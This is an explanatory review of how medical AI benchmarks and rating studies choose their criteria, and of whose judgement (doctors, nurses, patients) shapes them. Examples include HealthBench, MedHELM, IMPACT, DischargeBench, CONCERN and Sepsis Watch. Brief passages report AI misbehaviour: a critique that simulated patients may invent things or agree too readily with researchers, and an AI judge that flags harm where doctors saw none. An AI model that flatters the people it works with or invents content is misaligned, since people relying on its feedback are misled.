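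Nigam Shah, the senior author of MedHELM, called physician-written criteria "a very good way to do such evaluations" in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The MedHELM paper is more critical, arguing that HealthBench's rubrics reward exhaustive, risk-averse responses, which suit a chatbot working alone but not an assistant to a clinician.

The same tendency could matter to patients, since Bedi and colleagues compare the conversations to a direct-to-patient advice line. A response that lists nine possible causes of a headache can earn points for completeness and still leave the reader unsure whether to go to hospital tonight, though some patients may well want the full list. The doctors did consider this kind of problem, since communication quality is one of the five categories, but they also decided what good communication looks like on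 behalf of readers who mostly lack medical training.

*HealthBench Professional* has a similar gap with nurses, as doctors wrote its conversations and settled its rubrics. The conversations cover consultations about care, documentation and medical research. OpenAI launched the benchmark alongside ChatGPT for Clinicians, which is also open to physician assistants, pharmacists and nurses with advanced qualifications, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. A high score is evidence that doctors would approve of the responses, but a nurse asking how to space out a patient's medicines over a night shift might need something else.

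OpenAI has since drawn on a wider range of professions for at least one benchmark. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) credits more than 80 licensed mental health experts, a description that could include psychologists and social workers. The announcement also has a section on users' perspectives, but OpenAI names the experts, not the users, as collaborators on the benchmark.

Newer benchmarks can also reuse older criteria. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) takes the mental health conversations from HealthBench, with clinicians reviewing the selection. A choice that a doctor made for HealthBench can therefore enter a second benchmark without anyone asking patients about it.

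Other teams have adopted the rubric format. For *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 17,688 criteria from the records of 405 people with a cancer of the upper throat. The criteria fall under five headings: quality of the decision, use of the evidence, assessment of the patient's current state, faithfulness to the record, and safety. The benchmark also covers harm to patients in one of its six stages of care, which deals with side effects. None of the five headings is about whether the patient could understand the plan or would want it, though this may simply be because the benchmark is meant to test clinical reasoning.

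### MedHELM: comments on tasks, not on metrics

MedHELM describes its development as co-design with clinicians. The researchers reorganised tasks from an earlier review with the help of one clinician, producing a draft list of 98 tasks. In a survey, the 29 clinicians in the table then sorted groups of tasks into categories, rated how complete the list was (4.21 out of 5 on average) and left 107 comments. The researchers then expanded the list to 121 tasks. Twenty-six of the 29 clinicians worked at Stanford.

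The comments clearly had an effect, but the clinicians had no vote on what went into the list, so this was consultation rather than co-design as defined here. The one clinician who helped draft the list may have shaped it more than any of the 29 who commented on it, and counting participants would not show this.

The survey was also about tasks, not how to score them. For open-ended answers, the researchers took three qualities from earlier work: accuracy, completeness and clarity. A jury of AI models scores the answers, and 20 clinicians rated a sample on the same three qualities to check the jury. In one test, a model must write an empathetic reply to someone in counselling, but empathy is not among the three standard qualities.

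The nine models that Bedi and colleagues tested scored between 0.76 and 0.89 out of 1 on patient communication and education, their best category. The paper reports no ratings by patients, so these scores don't show whether patients find the models easy to understand. Some tests in the category also have little to do with being understood. In one, the model must identify whether a message came from the patient or from someone writing on the patient's behalf.

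These choices are still in use. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) presents MedHELM as a way to compare models across a "clinician-validated" set of tasks. Clinicians did validate the tasks, but a reader could easily assume that they validated the scoring as well.

### IMPACT: what a vote kept and cut

The IMPACT panel is the easiest to examine, because Yeh and colleagues published its make-up and its votes. A hospital group in Taiwan drafted the criteria, and nurses, pharmacists and dietitians joined doctors and engineers to discuss them at a symposium. The 58 panellists then commented in writing. Thirty-four were intensive care doctors and nine were other doctors, and 36 of the 58 came from Taiwan.

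In the final vote, panellists rated each of 24 detailed criteria as necessary, useful but not necessary, or not necessary. A criterion needed "necessary" from at least 30 of the 42 voters, and a separate rating of its relevance also had to be high enough. Accuracy of content won all 42 votes. Three criteria fell short:

- planning the next step, with 29 votes
- understanding of mechanisms, with 28
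- alternative options, with 27

The steering committee, whose eight members also voted, reviewed these three and removed them. Leaving out the committee's votes would not have changed which criteria passed the 70% rule.

Of the dropped criteria, patients would be most likely to notice the loss of "Alternative options". The researchers explain that it overlapped with two other criteria, one on covering the relevant body systems, tests and treatments, and one on weighing benefits against harms. The overlap is only partial, because an AI could recommend a ventilator, describe its benefits and risks correctly and cover every organ system without mentioning that a mask or comfort care was possible. The team had drawn on DISCERN, a 1999 checklist for judging written patient information about treatment choices, which includes a question on whether the text makes clear that there may be more than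 one option.

The dropped criterion might have been kept if patients had voted. If eight had joined the vote and all had called it necessary, the count would have been 35 out of 50, exactly 70%, but nobody knows how patients would have voted. The panel did keep a criterion called patient-centred care, which covers patients' values, goals and shared decisions, though it was among the three retained criteria with the least support. A strict marker could use this criterion to penalise an answer that offered only one option.

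Yeh and colleagues left patients out because the framework is for judging advice that clinicians will read. This is a good reason not to ask patients whether the wording is clear, but a weaker reason not to consult them on criteria about patients' values or which harms matter. In intensive care, relatives often have to speak for sedated patients. The researchers call the views of patients and families an essential topic for future work.

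Nurses held three places on the panel and had at most 7% of the 42 votes, so they could decide only a close result. None of the 21 surviving criteria mentions nursing workload. One is whether a recommendation is achievable with the available resources, which could include staff time. Another is whether the AI adjusts the interval between checks as the patient's physiology changes. An AI that ordered checks every 15 minutes could satisfy the second criterion, and whether it failed the first would depend on the assessor. The published votes are totals for the whole panel, so they don't show whether the nurses wanted something different from the doctors.

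### Reporting guidelines

Researchers use reporting guidelines to decide what a paper must include. McKinney and colleagues note that many journals now require them and that researchers can use them as a checklist when planning a study, so a guideline's items can influence what people measure as well as what they report.

The panels behind these guidelines have been broader than those behind the benchmarks. For CONSORT-AI, the 2020 guideline for trials of AI, 103 people took part in a two-round Delphi survey and 31 attended the meeting that followed. For DECIDE-AI, the 2022 guideline for early studies in clinics, the organisers consulted 151 experts from 20 kinds of stakeholder, and 16 people attended the meeting that followed. Both of the larger groups included patients or their representatives. A patient counted in these totals may have discussed the final list at the meeting or only filled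 in a questionnaire months earlier.

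## Studies in which doctors, nurses and laypeople rate AI answers

Leaving patients and nurses out when choosing criteria matters most if they would judge the same AI answer differently from doctors. Researchers could test this by asking all three groups the same questions about the same answers. Most rating studies instead ask doctors whether an answer is correct and laypeople whether it is clear or satisfying, so comparing their ratings reveals little about how far the groups disagree.

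### Three chatbots, five doctors and ten laypeople

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, took 30 questions that people had posted on a medical forum and put each one to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5. Five doctors and ten laypeople then rated all 90 answers from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written which. The two groups used different scales, and these are some of the average scores:

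| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Doctors: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Doctors: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Laypeople: clear steps to take | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Laypeople: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Laypeople: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |

Laypeople rated the three models similarly on trust but not on the other two scales, although the paper describes the lay ratings as favourable to all three models with little separation between them. On whether an answer gave clear steps to take, laypeople ranked the models in the same order as the doctors did on accuracy, with a wider gap between first and last (0.71, compared with 0.54 for the doctors). They ranked the models in the reverse order on ease of understanding.

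Afolabi and colleagues also checked whether doctors and laypeople rated the same individual answers highly. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of ratings rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated. Bold marks the statistically significant correlations.

| Lay rating and doctors' rating | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and accuracy | 0.03 | 0.12 | **0.47** |
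| Trust and logical consistency | **0.50** | 0.11 | **0.45** |
| Trust and potential harm | −0.34 | −0.01 | −0.14 |
| Ease and accuracy | **−0.37** | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Ease and completeness | **−0.38** | 0.09 | −0.09 |

Laypeople trusted Gemini's answers more when doctors considered them accurate, but their trust in ChatGPT's answers was almost unrelated to accuracy. They also found ChatGPT's more accurate and complete answers harder to understand. None of the scales that laypeople used correlated significantly with potential harm for any model, which is worrying because readers most need to distrust harmful answers.

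These correlations are unreliable, though. The study calculated 45, of which eight were significant, and chance would produce about two. The raters within each group also disagreed a lot. On a scale where 1 means that another panel of the same kind would give the same averages, the doctors' panel scored 0.49 and the lay panel 0.50. With averages this noisy, even two groups with identical views would show a correlation of only about 0.5 (the square root of 0.49 × 0.50). Gemini's 0.47 could therefore reflect nearly complete agreement, and the lower figures don't prove that the groups disagree. The laypeople were also about 25 years old on average, and nine of the ten lived in Europe, so their ratings are a poor guide to what older patients with several illnesses would trust.

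### Satisfaction and length

An earlier study by Kim, Chen and colleagues (2024), *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, selected 59 messages that patients had sent to their doctors and compared the clinicians' original replies with AI replies. Six clinicians rated information quality and empathy, and 30 laypeople rated satisfaction. Average satisfaction was 3.96 out of 5 for the AI replies and 3.05 for the clinicians' replies.

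Clinicians gave their highest ratings for quality and empathy to the AI's replies about hormonal conditions such as diabetes, while laypeople were most satisfied with its replies about heart problems. The difference in lay satisfaction could easily be chance, since the score was 4.09 (standard error 0.14) for heart questions and 4.00 (standard error 0.19) for hormonal ones. Kim and colleagues nevertheless present these results as a sign that the two groups value different things.

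Another problem is that the AI replies averaged 1,471 characters, nearly six times the clinicians' average of 254. People were more satisfied with longer replies from clinicians, but length made no clear difference among the AI replies. Readers may have been reacting more to curt messages from busy clinicians than to any particular merit of the AI. The laypeople also had not sent the messages themselves, and the only AI replies they saw came from the system that clinicians had already rated best.

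In a German survey, Schulz, Adämmer and colleagues (2026, *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication*) showed 224 people two answers to one question from an online health forum. A physiotherapist had written about 55 words of general advice, and ChatGPT-4 had written about 290 words with headings and detailed exercises. Everyone read the physiotherapist's answer first. The AI's answer scored higher for empathy (4.4 against 2.6) and for being easy to follow (4.4 against 3.1). This is good evidence that people preferred the longer answer in this one case, but it can't show how much of the difference came from the AI's tone and how much from the extra detail.

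Of the survey's 224 participants, 83 had a degree in a health-related field, and they answered the same questions about empathy and clarity as everyone else. Their preferences did not differ significantly from those of the other participants. However, about 86% of all participants favoured the AI on each quality, so there was little variation for training to explain.

### Patients and doctors who rated different things

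Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Between Knowledge and Care*, studied AI advice on type 2 diabetes in China. They asked 21 patients to recall questions they had asked AI tools, and collected 784. Doctors and researchers chose 66 of these to put to four models, and seven doctors scored the answers out of 120. GPT-4-turbo scored highest with 103 points and Kimi K2 lowest with 86.

The patients rated AI tools in general rather than these answers, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The patients gave the tools 9.05 out of 10 for convenience but only 5.62 for personalisation and 5.10 for psychological support. Chen and colleagues suggest that an answer that satisfies a patient could alarm a doctor who notices what is missing. This is plausible, but the study can't show how often it happens.

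The doctors also set the weights in the rubric, giving 30 points each to accuracy and safety, and 20 each to clarity, completeness and practical advice. Personalisation and emotional support got no points of their own, although patients had rated AI poorly on both and the doctors criticised it for both in interviews. Doctors also awarded the points for clarity. All seven held doctorates, while seven of the 21 patients had no schooling beyond primary level. The researchers could have asked those patients whether they found the same answers clear.

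### Why different questions can't reveal disagreement

This division of labour is common. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered 23 American studies of AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Clinicians took part in 21 of them, and patients or other laypeople in only five. Researchers typically asked the laypeople to rate the tone, guess whether a person or an AI had written the reply, or say which reply they preferred.

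Clinicians, by contrast, rated both accuracy and empathy. Nine of the 23 studies measured empathy, and all nine used ratings from clinicians or medical students, while very few asked laypeople. Even among the medical raters in a plastic surgery study by Soroudi and colleagues (2024), the more senior ones, a surgeon and a surgical fellow, judged accuracy, while two medical students judged empathy.

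When doctors, nurses and laypeople rate AI answers, the researchers decide whose judgment counts for each quality before they measure any disagreement. If doctors give an answer 3.5 for accuracy and laypeople give it 4.2 for clarity, the two groups haven't contradicted each other, because they rated different qualities. The ratings don't determine how much each score should count, so the researchers must still decide that themselves.

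Laypeople's ratings can't establish whether an answer is accurate, since most people can't check a drug dose. Chen and colleagues use the term "fluency illusion" for the way polished language makes weak medical content seem authoritative. Because laypeople can be misled in this way, it is also useful to ask them how accurate an answer seems. If they confidently accept an answer that contains a dangerous error, the gap between their rating and the facts is a measure of risk. Doctors' ratings of empathy are limited too, because doctors are guessing how a patient would feel.

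Doctors and laypeople sometimes agree when researchers ask them the same question. Hu and colleagues describe a dermatology study by Reynolds and colleagues (2024) in which seven doctors and three other people compared replies from doctors with replies from ChatGPT. Both groups preferred the doctors' replies in most cases. Three people are too few to say much about laypeople in general, but the result shows that laypeople don't always prefer AI replies.

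### Doctors, equity experts and consumers looking for bias

Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues at Google came closer to a fair comparison in *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024). They asked doctors, health equity experts (who study unfair differences in health) and consumers to look for bias in answers from Med-PaLM 2, a medical language model. All three groups used the same form, which covered six kinds of bias, including stereotyped language, information that is wrong for some groups, and failure to challenge a prejudiced question.

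Doctors, equity experts and consumers rated answers to the same 240 questions, 100 of which came from a set designed to provoke biased answers. When Pfohl and colleagues took the majority view within each group, consumers reported bias more often than doctors or equity experts did. Younger consumers reported more bias than older ones, and Black consumers reported more than White ones.

This doesn't prove that consumers were better at detecting bias, because there were no correct answers to check their ratings against. Pfohl and colleagues consider it possible that consumers drew on a wider range of experiences, or that they reported bias whenever they were unsure. Equity experts and doctors helped develop the form, so consumers were applying a definition of bias that professionals had shaped.

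Doctors and equity experts also disagreed on these 240 questions. Doctors reported bias in 7.8% of their individual ratings, and equity experts in 22.0% of theirs. But across the team's seven sets of questions about equity, the rates were similar (14.1% for doctors and 12.6% for equity experts). The gap between two groups therefore depends on the questions, and one dataset can't establish that equity experts are stricter in general.

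The rule for combining ratings matters too. Suppose that each doctor independently flags 7.8% of answers, that each equity expert flags 22%, and that three people from each group rate every answer:

| Rule | Doctors flag | Equity experts flag |
|---|---|---|
| One flag is enough | 22% | 53% |
| Two of the three must agree | 2% | 12% |

Real raters aren't independent, but Pfohl and colleagues found the same pattern. The groups differed more when one vote was enough than under majority voting.

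A majority of raters can also miss a real problem. In one answer, Med-PaLM 2 repeated a misconception about differences in skin thickness between Black and White patients. Only one of five doctors and one of five equity experts flagged it, so the answer would have passed a majority vote in either group. Because this was a factual error that someone could look up, a single well-founded objection should have been enough.

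Few researchers seem to have followed this design. Two years later, Chen and colleagues still wrote that studies rarely have patients and clinicians judge the same AI content. Schulz and colleagues asked their participants about discrimination, but with a single question about two physiotherapy answers, and 84% saw no difference between the answers.

### Nurses and AI-drafted replies

There is even less evidence on how nurses' judgements compare with doctors'. The clearest result in the review by Hu and colleagues comes from English and colleagues (2024), who tested AI drafts in a working message system with 12 nurses, 14 medical assistants, and 93 doctors and advanced practitioners. Nurses were more likely than the others to recommend the tool, and more than 90% of them believed it improved efficiency, empathy and tone. With only 12 nurses, one different answer would move that figure by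 about eight percentage points.

Another study in the review, by Afshar and colleagues (2024), began with 27 doctors, who used 17.5% of the AI's drafts. In a later period, after 17 nurses had joined, the group used 35.8%. The review doesn't give separate rates for nurses and doctors, so it's unclear whether the nurses explain the rise.

Both results fit the idea that nurses find the drafts more useful, but this may be because nurses handle more routine messages, for which drafts need less editing. To learn whether nurses and doctors have different standards, researchers would need to give both groups the same drafts and ask what is wrong with each one. A nurse might notice that a reply tells someone to call the clinic at an hour when nobody answers the phone, and a doctor might notice a missing drug warning.

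Grouping doctors, nurses and other staff as "clinicians" hides such differences, and so does assuming that all doctors agree. The doctors in the diabetes study ranked the four models almost unanimously over 66 questions, but in interviews they disagreed about the answers on complications. Some valued the cautious wording as a way to raise awareness, while others thought it would frighten patients.

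### A study that could separate facts from values

A better study would find out whether people disagree because they know different things or because they care about different things. It could work in four steps:

1. Patients with the condition, nurses and doctors all rate the same answers on the same scales, with "I can't judge this" as an option. The answers appear in random order and are similar in length.
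2. Readers write down what they would do next. Independent experts check whether those actions are safe, and check the medical claims against published evidence.
3. Everyone receives the corrections and rates the answers again. A comparison group rates them twice without seeing any corrections, to show how much ratings drift on their own.
4. Each group decides how much each quality should count, before anyone sees the models' scores. The researchers then publish the ranking under each group's weights.

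Suppose an answer tells someone with diabetes to test their blood sugar four times a day. Doctors rate the advice highly and patients rate it poorly. If patients raise their ratings after learning how the tests prevent dangerous lows, they disagreed mostly because they lacked that information. If they still rate it poorly because they can't stop work to do the tests, they accept the medical facts but weigh the burden differently, and more medical expertise wouldn't settle the disagreement.

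In the third step, patients may change their ratings out of deference. Researchers could reduce this by presenting the corrections without names or job titles, and by giving doctors the patients' comments as well. Doctors might also change their minds when they learn how readers understood an answer.

Such a study would need more raters than most have used. If raters were as inconsistent as those in the study by Afolabi and colleagues, the panels would need about 21 doctors and 40 laypeople to raise the reliability of their average ratings from roughly 0.5 to 0.8. Some of the inconsistency among laypeople probably reflects real differences between readers. The researchers should therefore report the spread of ratings as well as the average, because an answer that half of patients find clear and half find baffling can have the same average as one that everybody finds passable.

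### AI judges and simulated patients

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers often use one AI model to mark another's answers, as HealthBench does. They usually check the AI judge by comparing its marks with doctors' marks. Good agreement shows that the judge can stand in for doctors on that task, but it doesn't show that patients or nurses would give the same marks.

*DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) uses AI as both patient and judge to test whether a model can explain to patients what they need to know when they leave hospital. The model talks to a simulated patient, another language model with a medical history from real records and an assigned personality, education level and memory. The simulated patient then answers six questions about its care, and an AI judge marks the answers and the conversation.

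Jang and colleagues compared the judge with doctors, and the doctors with each other. In the first three rows below, 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The last row is a correlation between rankings.

| What they judged | Doctors with each other | AI judge with doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the conversation covered each topic | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Whether the simulated patient understood | 0.82 | 0.62 |
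| Whether each medical claim was appropriate | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Which conversations were better | 0.21 | 0.28 |

The judge came fairly close to the doctors on whether a topic had come up, but it was weaker on medical appropriateness, mostly because it flagged harm where doctors did not. In the last row, doctors broadly agreed that the conversations were good but disagreed on which were better, especially on clarity and clinical relevance, so an AI judge can't learn a reliable ranking from their ratings. It would make more sense to ask patients about clarity.

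Two emergency doctors also tested the simulated patients by talking to 48 of them. For every quality they rated, such as personality and health literacy, the doctors agreed in at least 91% of ratings that the portrayal was right. This shows that the simulated patients resembled what doctors expect of patients, but they may not misunderstand things the way real patients do. Jang and colleagues say they have not yet tested the benchmark against real conversations. The cases also exclude people with psychiatric or cognitive conditions and assume fluent English.

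The simulation is still a cheap way to find weaknesses, some of which a developer could fix before involving real people. GPT-5.5 scored 0.80 out of 1 for understanding with neutral simulated patients but only 0.53 with distrustful ones. All eight models did worst with distrustful patients. Jang and colleagues present the benchmark as this kind of screening step and say that a good score does not make a model ready to teach patients.

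The benchmark also shows how a checklist can unintentionally penalize good answers. One item measures whether the model discussed the procedures that the patient had in hospital. People admitted for an infection or during pregnancy often had no procedure, but the item still counted against the model even when the model explained the hospital stay well. Jang and colleagues found this by comparing scores across types of illness. A patient who had been in hospital for an infection and had no procedure might have noticed the problem by reading the checklist.

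### AI in place of patient contributors

Some researchers now use AI to simulate the patients who advise on research. NHS Golden Jubilee (2025), a Scottish hospital, announced a system meant to give research teams quick and varied input while supporting real patient panels. It said the system was designed to "enhance, not replace" real voices. Panels struggle to recruit people and to bring them together from different places, and the system is meant to help with this.

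According to HTN (2025), a health technology news site, the hospital reported that professional coordinators of patient involvement rated the AI's feedback as comparable to that of human panels in relevance and value. These coordinators can recognise useful feedback, but they are not the patients the system simulates, and they may find feedback relevant because it repeats what they already expect patients to say.

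Lammons, Wallis and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Lived Experience?*, criticise a platform called Panelyze, which uses Anthropic's Claude to create imaginary patients and run discussions among them. Its makers, Steele and colleagues, present it as a first pass before work with real people. Lammons and colleagues reply that even a first pass could displace the people it imitates, particularly when budgets are tight. They give four main reasons for concern:

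- the AI can invent things, or agree too readily with the researcher
- its training data may misrepresent marginalised groups
- its output may take the place of patients' own contributions
- researchers learn less when they don't have to talk to anyone

Their paper is an opinion piece by three involvement professionals and a member of the public, and it doesn't measure how often these problems occur. The professionals also have a stake, because Panelyze simulates their job too. But the third and fourth points would hold even if the AI's output were accurate. A simulated patient has no interests of its own to defend, while patients who advise on research can object, change the question or refuse to endorse the result.

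In *Lost in translation* (2026), Picker, a charity that surveys patients, compared four AI systems' accounts of an NHS inpatient survey with the actual findings. The systems generally reported the headline results correctly and kept to the patient's point of view. They were more likely to reframe patients' own comments and the findings on inequality, and different systems could give different accounts of similar evidence. Summarising a survey is easier than simulating a patient's views, because the system can copy the correct findings. If AI blurs the differences between groups even when summarising, it is a poor choice for representing the groups that panels fail to reach.

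A fairer test would have a simulated panel and a real panel separately review the same proposed metrics, then count the problems each missed. To match real patients, the simulated panel would need to raise points like the one about limited English in the Stanford interviews before anyone had written them down.

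## What deployed and tested systems show about missing measures

Rating studies show what people think of an AI system's output, but not whether their knowledge would improve the system or its evaluation. A few projects give more direct evidence. One team trained a model on patients' own reports of pain, and another predicted which patients would deteriorate from how nurses fill in charts. At Duke University's hospital, an anthropologist studied the nurses who acted on a sepsis model's alerts and found work that the usual metrics leave out.

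### Patients' pain as the label for knee X-rays

Radiologists usually grade knee osteoarthritis from an X-ray on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 to 4 and dates from research on white British people in the 1950s. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients, even when their X-rays have the same grade. Something outside the knee, such as stress, might make the pain worse, or the X-rays might contain signs of damage that the grade doesn't measure. The cause affects which treatment would help, because surgery can repair a damaged joint but can't relieve stress.

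In 2021 American researchers tested these explanations by changing the label. They used X-rays from 4,172 people who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Each person had filled in a questionnaire about pain during everyday movements, which gave a score from 0 to 100 for each knee. The researchers trained a neural network on about two thirds of the people to predict that score from the X-ray alone, and tested it on the rest. The network also learned to predict 19 features that radiologists had graded, so its training still relied partly on doctors' judgement.

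Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse on average than other patients' scores. Among people with the same radiologist's grade, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grade explained only 9% of it. Among people with the same score from the network, the gap fell to 6.1 points, which means the network explained 43%. It also did better on gaps by income and education:

| Pain gap between | Size in points | Explained by radiologists' grade | Explained by the network |
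|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients and others | 10.6 | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher incomes | 4.2 | 16% | 32% |
| People without and with a degree | 5.3 | 8% | 30% |

The network also predicted pain better than the grade did within racial groups, so it was not simply working out people's race from their X-rays. But the result depended on which patients were in the training data as well as on the label. When the team retrained the network without Black patients, it explained about half as much of the racial gap as it did with equally large training sets that included them.

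An evaluation that treated the radiologist's grade as the correct answer would have hidden all of this. A model that copied the grade would score perfectly, and the network would lose marks whenever it identified a painful knee that the radiologist had graded as mild. Scoring both against reported pain would favour the network only slightly in absolute terms, since it explained 16% of the variation in pain and the grade explained 10%. A developer who saw only those figures might have abandoned the project. The network's value became clear only because the team also measured the gaps between groups.

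The difference could matter for surgery, because patients with higher grades are more likely to get a knee replacement. The researchers simulated a rule under which a knee qualifies if it has both severe pain and severe osteoarthritis. Among Black patients' knees, 11% qualified with the radiologists' grade and 22% with the network's score, although both methods classed the same number of knees as severe overall. The researchers call this analysis speculative because they had no data on how surgeons decide. They also don't know which features of the knee the network uses, or whether patients would do better if doctors used its score.

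The patients supplied the label by filling in a questionnaire, but the researchers decided to train on it. The study is good evidence that the standard grade missed something important to patients, but it doesn't show whether a panel of patients would have found the problem. Many people with bad knees could have said that their pain didn't match their X-rays, and researchers had been publishing evidence of that mismatch for years. Using the pain as the label was new in 2021.

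### Nurses' charting as the input to a warning score

Nurses often notice from small signs, such as paleness or slight confusion, that a patient is getting worse. They write their concerns in the electronic record, but colleagues rarely read these comments, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*. With paper charts, a worried nurse could circle a value in red or put a coloured sheet at the front, but electronic records have nothing that stands out in the same way.

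CONCERN, an early warning system developed by a team led from Columbia University, relies on how nurses behave when they are worried. University of Colorado Anschutz's *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients* explains that nurses change how they measure a patient who concerns them. They may take vital signs more often or in the middle of the night, or give more as-needed medicines. These examples come from CODEX Learning Hub's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, an interview with a nurse researcher who was not one of the trial's authors. The model turns these patterns into an hourly risk score. Clinicians can click on the score for details, but it doesn't interrupt them.

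The team tested CONCERN in a year-long trial that randomly assigned 74 hospital units in two health systems to use it or to continue with usual care. The trial covered 60,893 hospital encounters, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%*. That article and Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* give these results for patients in the CONCERN units, compared with usual care:

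- a 35.6% lower risk of death
- a 7.5% lower risk of sepsis
- an 11.2% shorter stay in hospital
- a roughly 25% higher chance of transfer to intensive care

A later correction to the trial report changed the third result, which is now about 4% according to Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, a review of 28 randomised trials. The reduction in deaths is relative, so its practical size depends on how many patients would have died anyway. For example, if 30 of every 1,000 patients died under usual care, a reduction of that size would mean about 11 fewer deaths per 1,000.

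The rise in transfers is the most useful result for anyone choosing metrics. The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, listed unanticipated transfers to intensive care among the bad outcomes the system should reduce, but they rose while deaths fell. A hospital that had judged CONCERN on transfers alone would have called it a failure. Yin and colleagues point out that more transfers can mean staff recognised illness earlier and responded properly, while fewer can mean patients stayed well or avoided unnecessary intensive care. They recommend reading the number of transfers alongside deaths, cardiac arrests and whether each transfer was appropriate or late.

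The trial's main results don't show how many of the extra transfers patients wanted, or how having more patients affected intensive care staff. Peter Liu, who reviewed the trial for JournalFeed, advised hospitals to add intensive care capacity before adopting a system like this.

Nurses' knowledge may explain the fall in deaths, but the trial can't confirm this because it compared CONCERN with usual care, not with an identical display that used only vital signs. Some of the benefit could have come from giving staff any hourly score they were willing to look at. Evidence on other predictive systems doesn't settle the question. In the review's main analysis, those systems had no clear effect on deaths, with an odds ratio of 1.22 and a plausible range from 0.61 (a large benefit) to 2.31 (a large harm). That analysis left out CONCERN, which also ran in intensive care units, and its six trials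 of all types of surveillance had less than a quarter as many observations as CONCERN had encounters. No trial has yet compared the main types of surveillance directly.

The nurses on these units influenced each patient's score through their charting, much as patients influence a model through their records, but supplying data is also different from having a say. CONCERN has a stronger link to participation than the knee study because its lead researcher, Sarah Rossetti, holds a post in nursing as well as in informatics. The project fits the idea that people who know nursing look for different signals, but a single example can't show that ward nurses at a planning meeting would have proposed the same thing.

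Nurses could probably help identify where the CONCERN score might fail. In the CODEX Learning Hub interview, Gleason says that charting habits vary between hospitals, units and even nurses on the same unit. On a hectic shift, staff may take vital signs on time but enter them much later. A nurse with too many patients may also skip the extra checks that would have raised the score. If so, CONCERN would work worst on understaffed shifts, when patients most need it. A team could check this by reporting CONCERN's performance separately for well-staffed and understaffed shifts, because a breakdown by age, sex and race would not show the difference.

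Once nurses know that extra checks raise the score, they may also start charting with that in mind. Gleason sees a possible benefit, as nurses would have an effective way to show that they are worried. But this charting could also mean more typing. The protocol's patient outcomes don't include nurses' time, although the team planned to evaluate the system's usability.

Patients and families can affect the score too. A relative who fetches the nurse may prompt an extra set of vital signs, which then counts towards the patient's risk score. This happens only if the nurse takes the relative seriously, so families whom staff tend to dismiss would have less effect on the score.

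### The phone calls behind Sepsis Watch

Alert systems can fail nurses even when they don't use AI. In a proposal for a better model, the Duke Institute for Health Innovation reports that unexpected transfers and deaths did not fall after Duke's hospital built the points-based National Early Warning Score into its electronic records. It also reports that nurses became so used to the alarms that they stopped responding properly, a problem known as alarm fatigue.

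Sendak, Futoma and colleagues chose a different design for Sepsis Watch, the deep learning system they built for Duke's emergency department (*The Human Body is a Black Box*, 2019). A nurse watches an iPad that lists patients at risk and phones the doctor responsible for anyone at high risk, so the system doesn't alert doctors directly. If the doctor agrees that the patient needs treatment for sepsis, the nurse follows the case on the iPad until treatment is complete.

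This arrangement was difficult for the rapid response nurses, who ran the system. They had to phone doctors about patients they had not seen, using a model that gave a level of risk but no reason for it. The calls also reversed the usual hierarchy and caused some tension at first, according to Royer (2020), who summarised a study of the project for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Some emergency doctors did not regard sepsis as a priority for their department and felt that the calls interfered with their professional judgement. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* describes how the nurses found ways to make sure doctors followed up without annoying them too much, such as drawing on what they knew about the team's schedules.

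In *Repairing Innovation*, the study Royer summarised, Elish and Watkins call this "repair work", meaning the work of mending relationships between staff that a new technology has disrupted. They argue that nurses did most of it and that hospitals often overlook and undervalue such work. Part of it was emotional labour, because nurses had to judge how to present a risk score so that a busy doctor would listen.

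Neither sensitivity nor the share of correct alerts includes any of this. The model's score is the same whether the nurse's phone call is quick or takes three attempts and some tact. Outside pressure also affects what a hospital counts. Since 2015, the US agency that runs Medicare has required hospitals to report how often they follow a set protocol for treating sepsis, and it publishes the results. Sepsis Watch aimed to improve patients' outcomes by raising compliance with treatment guidelines. A hospital therefore has a much stronger reason to count completed treatments than phone calls.

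Ignoring the calls could also lead a hospital to misunderstand why the system works. Duke's managers believed that sepsis care had improved dramatically. Royer reports that Elish and Watkins wondered whether the nurses' calls had helped by keeping sepsis in doctors' minds, independently of the model's predictions. If so, a hospital that bought the software and replaced the calls with automatic messages might lose most of the benefit. A trial could test this by having nurses in some units make regular reminder calls without the model.

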